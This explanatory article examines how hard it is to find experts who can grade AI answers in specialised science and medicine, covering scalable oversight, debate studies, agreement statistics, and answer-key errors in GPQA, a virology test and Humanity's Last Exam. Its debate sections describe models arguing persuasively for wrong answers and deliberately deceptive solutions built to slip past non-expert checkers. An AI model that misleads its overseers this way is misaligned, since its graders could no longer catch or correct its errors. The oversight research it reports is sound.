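# The shortage of experts who can grade AI answers in specialized science and medicine

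## What it takes to grade a specialist answer

Large language models now answer questions that used to need a specialist, such as which product an organic reaction will give, what to do next for a patient with an odd heart rhythm, or whether the data in a research paper support its main claim. Somebody has to grade these answers by judging whether each one is right, whether it is better than another, or whether it meets a criterion. Developers use these verdicts to train or evaluate AI systems. Graders are easy to find for school mathematics, but in specialized science and medicine there may be only a handful, their time is expensive, and they often disagree with one another.

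Developers need answers graded for training, capability tests and safety tests. During training, a model produces many answers to a question, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. If the grader rewards fluent mistakes, the model will make more of them. In a capability test, developers give the model a fixed set of questions and report the share it gets right, so a wrong grade distorts the score but doesn't change the model. In a safety test of whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, evaluators need someone who can tell a working laboratory protocol from one that only looks plausible, which in practice means a virologist.

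Researchers call the problem of supervising a system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments instead of doing the underlying task. The evidence for debate is still mostly theoretical, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a dependency trap in which people most want AI's help where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but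 need expert judgment to establish that the help can be trusted.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

The most direct way to grade a specialist answer is to have a domain expert, someone trained in the exact field of the question, read and judge it. This works on any answer, including one that nobody anticipated. But people outside the field have little way to check the verdict, and the expert has to grade every new answer.

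With an answer key, an expert records the correct answer once, and afterwards anyone can compare responses with it, including a capable person from another field or a language model. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that if a question has exactly one correct answer, grading only requires checking whether the response matches it. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the grading models can get by with weaker reasoning than the models taking the test because they are given the reference answer or the full solution. But if the key is wrong, every correct response will be marked wrong.

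Many medical questions can be answered correctly in more than one wording, so graders use a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might award five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and deduct three for a wrong aspirin dose. The grader then judges each criterion separately instead of judging the whole answer at once.

Finally, a grader can wait for a test to show whether the answer was right. A chemist can run the reaction, or a surgeon can remove the tumour and have a laboratory identify it. After that, nobody's opinion of the answer matters much, but the wait may be long and the experiment may never happen. In a survey of 637 US and UK researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a large share of respondents already reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026) discusses the survey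 with one of its leaders in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

A grader can be less capable than the system that produced the answer, because producing an answer usually means searching through many possibilities, while checking it means looking at one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to two older distinctions. Psychologists separate recall from recognition (people can recognize a name they could not recall), and computer scientists separate finding a solution from verifying it, which is the subject of the P versus NP problem.

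Mathematics offers an extreme example. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the theorem, two tools confirmed that the released proof proved that statement, and several independent programs checked the steps. None of those programs could have found the proof, and no one had to understand it before it was checked. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported error-free machine checks on November 21, while the November 22 draft of his readable guide to the argument still relied on thirteen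 hypotheses that it did not prove.

No software can verify a diagnosis the way Lean verifies a formal proof. Without an exact check, a grader's verdict is only an estimate of quality, and picking the answers with the best verdicts raises the average without guaranteeing that any of them is correct, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes. Even ordinary written mathematics gives less clear evidence than a formal proof. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard problems. On all but a few problems, the share of steps they judged correctly, with human annotators as the reference, was higher than the share they had solved correctly. A checker that approved every step without reading it would match the solve rate, so only the margin above that rate shows skill at checking.

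The advantage of checking an answer over producing one shrinks, and can vanish, in several situations that are common in specialist work. One is a question with many acceptable answers. A physician can write one sound treatment plan fairly easily, but a grader has to decide whether someone else's unusual plan falls just inside or just outside the acceptable range. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice* gives this as a case where producing can be easier than checking. Another is a question that tests recall of a single fact. A grader who has never learned which enzyme a drug blocks will not recognise the right name either, and must look it up or guess. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a physician's review (Ashoo, 2026), refers to a growing body of research suggesting that even physicians frequently miss errors in AI-generated medical information.

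Graders check answers against a key or rubric, but someone first has to produce it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes this argument about language models that write lists of acceptable answers. The models typically err by leaving answers out, and reviewers have trouble catching these omissions because nothing on the list points to what is missing. A human expert drafting a rubric alone seems likely to make the same kind of error, and every later grade would then rely on the incomplete rubric.

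### Three limits on grading

Grading reaches the availability limit when no second qualified person can check the first one's verdict, or none will do it for a realistic fee. The lone expert may well be right, but nobody else can tell. Splitting the question sometimes helps. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method for tasks beyond any single expert's competence. The method collects "complementary labels", which are statements that a particular option is wrong. For example, a cardiologist who can't name the right diagnosis may still be able to rule out a heart condition. From enough of these partial verdicts, the method estimates how often an AI system is right without a full answer key, but it still needs a specialist for each part.

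The cost of grading is the number of answers multiplied by the graders per answer, the time each grader spends per answer, and their hourly pay. To use invented figures, if two graders each spend fifteen minutes on each of 1,000 answers at $150 an hour, the work takes 500 hours and costs $75,000. A large developer could easily afford that for a one-off test. But training that needs verdicts on 100,000 answers would cost $7.5 million, and at that price the developer starts looking for a cheaper alternative to specialist graders.

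The disagreement limit applies when qualified graders' verdicts are too inconsistent to separate a better answer from a worse one. A developer can sometimes solve this by paying for more graders. This works when graders differ because they get tired or misread things, since those errors tend to cancel out, and the number needed depends on how noisy each grader is. But if graders belong to rival schools of thought, or the question leaves out something they need to know, adding more of them will only give a more precise estimate of the same split.

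More than one of these shortages can be present at once. The binding limit is the one whose relief would improve grading when relieving the others would not. For example, cost is the binding limit if a larger budget would bring in more virologists and their verdicts would settle the question. If virologists are already grading the answer and are evenly divided, a larger budget would not help.

A type of question is ungradable when no affordable procedure can reliably tell a better answer from a worse one. Such a question may still have a right answer, and a new laboratory test could make it gradable.

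### How researchers measure disagreement

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of items on which qualified graders give different verdicts. It can mislead when most answers deserve the same verdict, since two people who passed nearly everything without reading it would rarely differ. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

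Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each gave out passes and fails at random, in their usual proportions. Suppose two chemists mark the same 100 answers and each passes 80. They both pass 70, both fail 10, and differ on the other 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. If they marked at random, both would pass an answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each chemist had passed only 50 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

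A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think in terms of disagreement. In those terms, the chemists disagreed on 20 answers, compared with the 32 expected by chance. They also caution that kappa can be close to 0 even when graders agree on 85% of items, if the items are all very similar. A low kappa should therefore be read alongside the raw agreement rate, since it doesn't show on its own that the graders are unreliable.

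For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from some graders being stricter than others or from graders being inconsistent. An ICC of 0.9 means a single grader's score mostly reflects the answer, while 0.4 means more than half of the variation comes from something else. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the batch. If all the answers are about equally good, the same grader error makes up a larger share of the variation and the ICC falls, which is a problem when the answers come from two strong models that differ only slightly.

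### Pathologists and breast biopsies

Experts disagreed with each other long before they began grading AI answers. Breast biopsies are a good example, because treatment depends on what a pathologist finds under the microscope, and doctors usually take that reading as the truth. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 practising pathologists in eight US states. Each read 60 cases from a pool of 240, with one slide per case. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists produced the answer key by reading every case separately and then meeting to settle their differences.

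Across 6,900 readings, the participants agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but agreement varied widely. Atypia means cells that look abnormal but are not cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means cancer cells that remain inside a milk duct.

| Reference diagnosis | Cases | Participants' agreement with it | Panel members' agreement with it before they conferred |
|---|---|---|---|
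| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | 97% |

So the same people, looking at the same kind of slide, could grade invasive cancer well but could barely grade atypia. How well experts can grade answers depends on the kind of question, and it can vary widely within a single field.

The study upset many pathologists. CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a roundtable in the laboratory trade press, opens with their concern at the suggestion that nearly a quarter of readings might be wrong. But Elmore and colleagues had deliberately overrepresented difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of the set, against 4–10% of biopsies in practice. Participants could not ask for another slide or a colleague's opinion. A reading that differed from the panel's was also not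 necessarily wrong. The panel's three members had independently reached the same diagnosis on only 75% of cases, and Elmore and colleagues acknowledged that there was no evidence that the panel's classifications predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did. An AI system that scored 80% against such an answer key might be worse than the panel, or might disagree with it on cases where the panel was unsure.

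More experienced graders do somewhat better. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the reference diagnosis 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read twenty or more. Shared criteria may help more. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* lists older studies of borderline lesions, including one by Rosai in which five pathologists never all agreed on a case. In another, by Schnitt and colleagues, six pathologists who had studied standardized criteria beforehand all agreed on 58% of cases. The two studies used different slides, so the comparison is loose.

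Discussing cases has mixed effects on how well experts agree. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen expert breast pathologists from the United Kingdom and Ireland judged whether atypia was present in ten difficult cases. Agreement was 64.1%, but multi-rater kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.22. The pathologists were unanimous on two cases at first and on four after two consensus meetings, though fewer of them took part by then. In one case the majority reversed, from ten of thirteen seeing atypia to three of nine.

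Some of the inconsistency comes from individual readers disagreeing with themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists who read the same atypia slide twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Extra readings could average out much of this inconsistency, but they would take more of the experts' time. They would help less with the last of the ten British and Irish cases, on which nine experts still split five to four after meeting twice to discuss it.

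## GPQA and the virology test: questions that outsiders cannot check with the web

Everyone in the biopsy studies had trained to read slides. A developer short of specialists would rather hire capable people from other fields and let them look things up. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a question set that tests how well such people do. They wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them.

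Experts with doctoral-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote four-option questions in their own fields and recorded the correct answers. A second expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then three skilled non-experts tried to answer it with unrestricted web access. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses these questions, reports that the main set has 448 questions and describes the non-experts as people with PhDs in other sciences. The non-experts spent over 30 minutes per question on average and were offered large bonuses for correct answers, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain their scores.

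| Who answered | Share matching the answer key |
|---|---|
| Domain experts | 65% |
| Domain experts, after discounting mistakes they recognized | 74% |
| Skilled non-experts with the web | 34% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Rein and colleagues got the 74% figure by reading the responses in which an expert had disagreed with the answer key. In about a quarter of them, the expert acknowledged a mistake. Counting those responses as agreement adds roughly 9 points (a quarter of 35%) to the original 65%. In the remaining 26%, either the question was faulty or the expert was wrong without noticing, and the scores don't show which.

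### Grading by working out the answer

A non-expert could grade an AI system by answering each question and checking whether the system chose the same option. This grader would pass only 34% of the system's right answers and, assuming the grader's own mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, reject about 78% of its wrong ones. If the system is right on 90% of questions, the grader would judge 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.78, or about 38%, of its answers correctly, compared with 90% for a grader who passed every answer unread.

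A domain expert who graded in the same way would grade about 67% of answers correctly, which is still worse than marking every answer correct. Only about 22% of the answers the expert rejected would be wrong. So once a model answers such questions much better than a specialist does, the specialist's own attempt is a poor check on the model's answers.

The non-experts in the GPQA study never saw reasoning for a chosen answer, so the 34% measures only what outsiders can find out alone. Real graders usually do see some reasoning. An explanation gives an outsider something to check, such as a formula to look up or a calculation to repeat, but a persuasive one can also lead them to accept a wrong answer. Measuring how well outsiders judge an argued answer needs a separate experiment, and *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides material for one. A language model drafted a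 deceptive solution to each of 198 GPQA questions, and experts edited 165 of the drafts. The experts aimed for errors subtle enough to get past a non-expert who had time to search the web and redo the calculations.

### The Diamond subset

Developers mostly report scores on those 198 questions, known as the Diamond subset. Each question had to meet two conditions. First, both experts chose the answer marked correct, or one chose it and the other made a clear mistake. Second, at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the evaluation company Vals AI, also lists the second condition.

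If two experts are each right 65% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, of questions. The 65% comes from the unfiltered set of 546 questions, and Diamond's 198 questions are only 36% of that set. Diamond is 44% of the 448-question main set, but that share isn't comparable with the 42% because the main set had already been filtered.

The second filter accounts for some of the difference. If each non-expert had a 34% chance of answering each question correctly, two or more of the three would be right about 27% of the time. Removing those questions would leave 31% of the 546, or about 169. Two things raise this number. Some questions are easier for everybody, so both experts are right more than 42% of the time, and the first filter also lets in questions on which one expert slipped.

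Agreement between two experts is a fairly strong defence against wrong answer keys. On the most pessimistic reading, every question in the 26% has a wrong key. If experts pick a wrong key no more often than chance, both would pick it one time in sixteen, and wrong keys would make up only about 3% of the questions on which two experts agreed with the key. The share would be higher if experts tend to have the same misconceptions as the question writers.

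The filters also distort the human scores on Diamond. They raise the experts' score, which LabIndex, a site that catalogues AI benchmarks, lists as 81.3%. Those experts' own answers helped decide which questions were included, so a fresh group would probably do worse. The filters also lower the non-experts' score. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so their average cannot exceed 33.3%.

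That rules out 34% as a Diamond score, although *USA* and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another evaluator's page, both give 65% and 34% as the human results on Diamond. The mix-up affects claims about when AI overtook the experts. A model that scored 75% on Diamond would be 10 points above the 65% usually quoted for experts but 6 points below their actual score on those questions.

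### Scores above 95%

On September 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's GPQA ranking with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI had by then stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as clearly saturated.

A test with errors in its answer key has a noise ceiling, a score above which it stops measuring ability. LabIndex reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid and at least 90% are valid. Recchia and colleagues had 20 experts, 17 of them with a PhD in a relevant field, go through the questions again. These experts disagreed with the question writers on only seven of the 198, or 3.5%, and for several of these, one of the original experts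 had also expressed doubt.

If Epoch AI's estimate of 8% is right, about 16 of the 198 questions are faulty. A model that answered the other 182 correctly and never matched a faulty key would score 92%. Gemini's score would then mean that it matched the key on at least seven of the 16 faulty questions, where blind guessing would match about four. It may have predicted the mistakes that question writers tend to make, or the questions may have been in its training data, which Epoch AI warns can inflate scores. Or the estimate may be too high. With only seven faulty questions, the ceiling would be about 96.5%, almost exactly the best model's current score.

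Score differences between the top models now mean very little. Epoch AI once measured about 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose announced score was 65%, and attributed the gap to differences in how the test was run.

If a model scores above the experts without having memorized the questions, it agrees with the question writers more often than other experts in their fields do. That takes a great deal of knowledge across three sciences. But the score can't show that the model knows more than the writers, because their answers are the key. If the model gave a better answer than the key, it would be marked wrong, and it would take a domain expert to notice.

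In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched seven benchmarks for questions that stronger models were more likely to miss than weaker ones, a pattern that suggests a wrong answer key. To measure how well the method worked, they had a strong AI model judge the disputed answers. For GPQA Diamond, they instead assumed that every key was right, because judging its answers takes domain expertise.

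### Non-experts judging with AI help

Rein and colleagues built GPQA partly for experiments on scalable oversight. One design, called sandwiching, uses an AI system that knows more than unaided non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from it, and the experts' answer key shows whether they succeeded. Models that match the key 95% of the time are now too accurate for this design. Researchers can still tell a model to argue for a wrong answer, but that is a different test from catching the model's unintended mistakes.

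*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included GPQA among nine tasks, with each question cut to two options. Weaker language models stood in for the human supervisors. In the debate condition, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time.

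On the group of tasks that included GPQA, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. GPT-3.5 also did somewhat better after a debate than when it answered the question with no help, but Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse.

Debate clearly helped most of the judges when the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see, as in a second version of the GPQA task. Letting the judge read the text helped even more. Debate seems to have helped mainly by passing on missing information, but most GPQA questions are hard for outsiders even when they have the information. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its own side, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The judges found it equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one.

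Human judges may behave differently from weak models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same. When the researchers combined weighted votes from several people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

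This is better evidence for debate than the earlier work with AI judges, but the human judges started below the 50% expected by chance and ended less than 8 points above it, which is too inaccurate for a developer to use their verdicts as an answer key. The AI judges in the same study started with much higher accuracy but improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found AI judges more accurate than people. After a debate, language models prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people.

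*Confirmation bias* reports more discouraging results from two studies in which people were told that an AI system was usually but not always right. The simple forms of help tested brought no overall gain, though in the first study, arguments for both answers helped people when the system was wrong. In the second, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A search that turns up relevant but inconclusive pages could easily have this effect on a GPQA question. The paper also reanalyses an earlier, more hopeful experiment and finds that the human judges probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. GPQA's non-experts would rarely have that advantage.

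The form of the model's help also affects people's accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a fact-checking study in which people saw the evidence the model had gathered but not its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right and did not fall where it was wrong. Hiding the verdict seems to keep people thinking for themselves, but it helps only if they can interpret the evidence. An outsider reading a paper on organic synthesis may not be able to.

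A critique from a second model is another kind of help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI judges on code and logic puzzles, where a program can establish the right answer. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. A single critique was about as good as a full debate. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without checking it. Non-experts reading an objection about quantum operators would be tempted to do the same.

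Breaking an argument into small steps can make some specialist answers checkable without a specialist. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a solution as steps which an AI judge can check separately, and certifies the answer only if every step passes. On 65 Diamond questions it certified 34 answers, and 33 of them matched the key. Only six of the original answers were wrong, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method catches errors. The larger limitation is that the system declined to certify 26 of the 59 correct answers (44%) because it couldn't put their reasoning into checkable form.

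### The Virology Capabilities Test

GPQA's experts agreed with the answer key often enough to leave a usable set of questions, but specialists agreed with the key far less often on a test of virology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents 322 questions about practical laboratory work, written with dozens of virologists who had PhD-level expertise. The questions cover some of the tacit knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks. Other virologists answered questions matched to their own specialties, with access to the internet, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them.

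Part of the gap between the virologists' 22.1% and GPQA's 65% comes from the format. Each virology question lists several statements, and a respondent gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. A model that judged 85% of statements correctly would score about 44%. The per-statement figures are invented and the calculation assumes independent errors, but it shows how a moderate difference in knowledge could double the score. It also suggests that the virologists may have agreed with the answer key on most statements.

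Errors in the answer key could also explain some of the low scores. Gema, Leang and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed in an older general test. Practical questions are also hard to write a key for, because two good laboratories may solve the same problem differently and the question writer may record only one solution. Still, o3's score of 43.8% is evidence that a large part of the key is sound. Guessing would get a five-statement question right about once in 32 tries, so a model can't reach that score on a mostly arbitrary key unless it has learned the question writers' conventions better than the virologists had. In that case, the score would be weaker evidence that the key is correct.

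Matching questions to specialties should have reduced the effect of narrow expertise but probably didn't remove it, since two people who work on the same family of viruses may use entirely different techniques.

A chemistry test shows how to tell whether experts score low because their expertise is narrow or because the answer key is wrong. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 questions without seeing the papers behind them. They averaged 73.3%, yet at least five of the eight chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of questions, and one chemist scored 94.1% within his own domain. When two or three chemists missed the same question, they mostly chose different wrong options. If another option had been as good as the keyed answer, they should have mostly chosen that one. The individual scores were therefore low because each chemist had gaps in his or her knowledge, and the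 group's answers supported the key.

The same check would work in virology if enough specialists answered the same questions. With the invented figures above, five virologists voting on each statement would get about 89% of statements right and match the whole key on about 54% of questions. That is well above the score of any one of them, and above o3's. If the votes instead consistently favored an answer that differed from the key, the error would more likely be in the key.

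Two extra opinions per question may not be enough to establish the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 questions based on medical licensing exams, most chosen because GPT-4 had disagreed with the key. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Neither clinician chose the keyed answer on 97 of the questions. Those questions might have been too hard, the key might have been wrong, or the mostly UK-based clinicians might have followed British practice where the exam assumed American practice. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell which, and left those questions out of their results.

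Leaving questions out is harder to justify in a safety test, where the hardest ones may matter most. If the virology questions are difficult and their answer keys are correct, a model that doubles the specialists' score might give a novice better laboratory advice than most virologists could. But if many of the answer keys reflect one laboratory's habits, the same score overstates the danger.

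## Humanity's Last Exam: answer keys that reviewers could not check

In early 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is newer and much larger than GPQA. For GPQA, two other experts in the field tried to answer each question before its key was final. The two organizations didn't require this for HLE. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes the test.

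The public set has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41%, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options.

The organizers used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to grade each response against the answer key. They told it not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, which meant it would not flag errors in the key.

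### Keeping the questions that models fail

Before a contributor could submit a question, the organizers' system tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts.

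Each question then received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the relevant field, who suggested improvements. About 6,000 questions remained after that round. In a second round, organizers and expert reviewers approved the final questions and kept some private to check later whether models had memorized the public ones.

The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

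Reviewers judged whether a question was precise, had a single answer and met the other guidelines. The organizers did not expect them to verify full solutions, because many submissions were too advanced and specialized. In their preprint, the organizers had excused reviewers from verifying any solution that would take more than five minutes to check.

This was understandable, because a doctorate in chemistry doesn't prepare someone to check a claim about a different branch of chemistry, and even the right specialist might need hours. Hypothetically, paying two people $100 an hour to spend two hours each on each of the final 2,500 questions would cost $1 million, twice the prize pool. A large sponsor could afford that, but finding two suitable people for every narrow topic would probably have been harder.

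Skipping the answer-key check was especially risky because the questions had already been filtered to keep those that models got wrong. When a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter removes most of the sound questions but lets nearly all of the wrongly keyed ones through.

If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and the models missed all of them, those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. An initial error rate of just under 3% would be enough to leave wrong keys on 15% of the questions that passed. The real figures must differ, since many attempts were probably revisions of the same question and reviewers would have caught some mistakes.

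Stronger models increase the share of wrong keys among the questions that pass. If models missed only 5% of the sound questions and 5% of drafts still had wrong keys, about half of the questions that passed would have wrong keys.

### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its staff had found some of the questions puzzling, so they recruited experts in both fields to examine the recorded answers and the reasoning behind them. They also used FutureHouse's own AI research tools. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the audit as a combination of human review and AI analysis.

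FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of these questions. The margin covers chance variation, but not the possibility that FutureHouse's own reviewers were wrong.

One disputed question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine may be used after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, and the contributor cited the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing medicines. FutureHouse read the same standard and found that the one-hour limit applied to single-dose vials. It concluded that staff must use an ampule immediately, and an independent expert agreed. The confusion likely came from a slide FutureHouse found on the California pharmacy board's website. The key looks wrong, and a pharmacist with the standard at hand could probably have caught the mistake quickly.

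Another question is about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The key is nectar, and the contributor wrote that several papers had recorded it. FutureHouse couldn't find those papers. It found reports of nectar feeding in related insects, and a study of stomach contents that turned up aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. That evidence makes the key doubtful but doesn't refute it. The question is only about what has been recorded, so a single old field report would make the key correct, and a reviewer could search for a long time without finding it.

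FutureHouse blamed the incentive to stump the models, which it thought had produced many "gotcha" questions. For one of these, the answer key gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave as a noble gas.

### The organizers' reply

Before release, the organizers ran their own check by recruiting students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full. They looked for common faults, such as open-ended wording, and removed or revised other questions with similar faults. Then they repeated the check on another 200. Auditors, organizers and the original question writers discussed each reported error until they agreed. The organizers' final estimate of the expert disagreement rate was 15.4%, with a sampling error of about 5 points either way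 for a sample of 200.

After FutureHouse's audit, the exam's organizers arranged a separate peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Several reviewers took part, and question writers could defend their answers. The rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, and the organizers consider that method and result close to FutureHouse's. They report that in several cases, confirming the answer required a decades-old paper or a basic concept that only one reviewer knew.

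They are right that a rule based on one dissenter can exaggerate the number of errors. Suppose that every key is sound and that each reviewer, working independently, wrongly objects to a share q of them. With n reviewers per question, the share that attracts at least one objection is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Reviewers per question | Flagged if q = 5% | Flagged if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
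| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |

With three reviewers, a false-alarm rate of about 9% each would be enough to flag 25% of the questions without a single wrong key.

But the organizers' own figures suggest that most of the flags were not false alarms of this kind. If they had been, two of the three reviewers would have objected to the same question only about 2% of the time, and discussion should have cleared nearly all the flags. Instead, the rate fell only from 25% to 18%. A misconception shared by reviewers could also explain this, but the question writers had a chance to correct it.

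Extra reviewers also find more real errors. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a particular wrong key, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three reviewers working independently will notice it. Some of the extra flags under a one-dissenter rule will therefore be correct, and a group that requires agreement may overrule the only reviewer who knows the relevant literature.

The organizers also argue that some answers come from contributors' hands-on experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify from publications. That is plausible, since the rules allowed unpublished research. But it better explains why an answer lacks published support than why it conflicts with published work, and FutureHouse's 29% figure is for answers that conflict. An experienced chemist may well know that a published procedure fails in practice, but a reviewer can't distinguish that chemist from one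 who made a mistake in the lab.

The availability limit applies to such an answer even if it is correct. The organizers' rules required answers that domain experts would accept, and other experts have little reason to accept a result that only one laboratory has seen. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment, but that would cost far more than a review.

Their last argument is that, on multiple-choice questions asking for the most plausible option, some outside reviewers looked for sources to support an open-ended answer instead of comparing the options. This may apply to the snakefly question, where three of the other foods were native to New Zealand and the contributor believed that no snakefly had ever been found there. But only 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice, so this can't explain most objections if they are spread evenly over question types.

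### How high a perfect score could be

If d is the share of questions with wrong keys, a model's expected score is

score = (1 − d) × a + d × m

where a is its accuracy on the sound questions and m is how often it happens to match a wrong key. A perfect answerer has a = 1 and, by definition, m = 0. If all 15.4% of the disputed keys are wrong, it scores 84.6%, which is HLE's noise ceiling under that assumption. On the biology, chemistry and health subset, the organizers' 18% gives a ceiling of 82%. FutureHouse's 29% gives 71% for text-only chemistry and biology.

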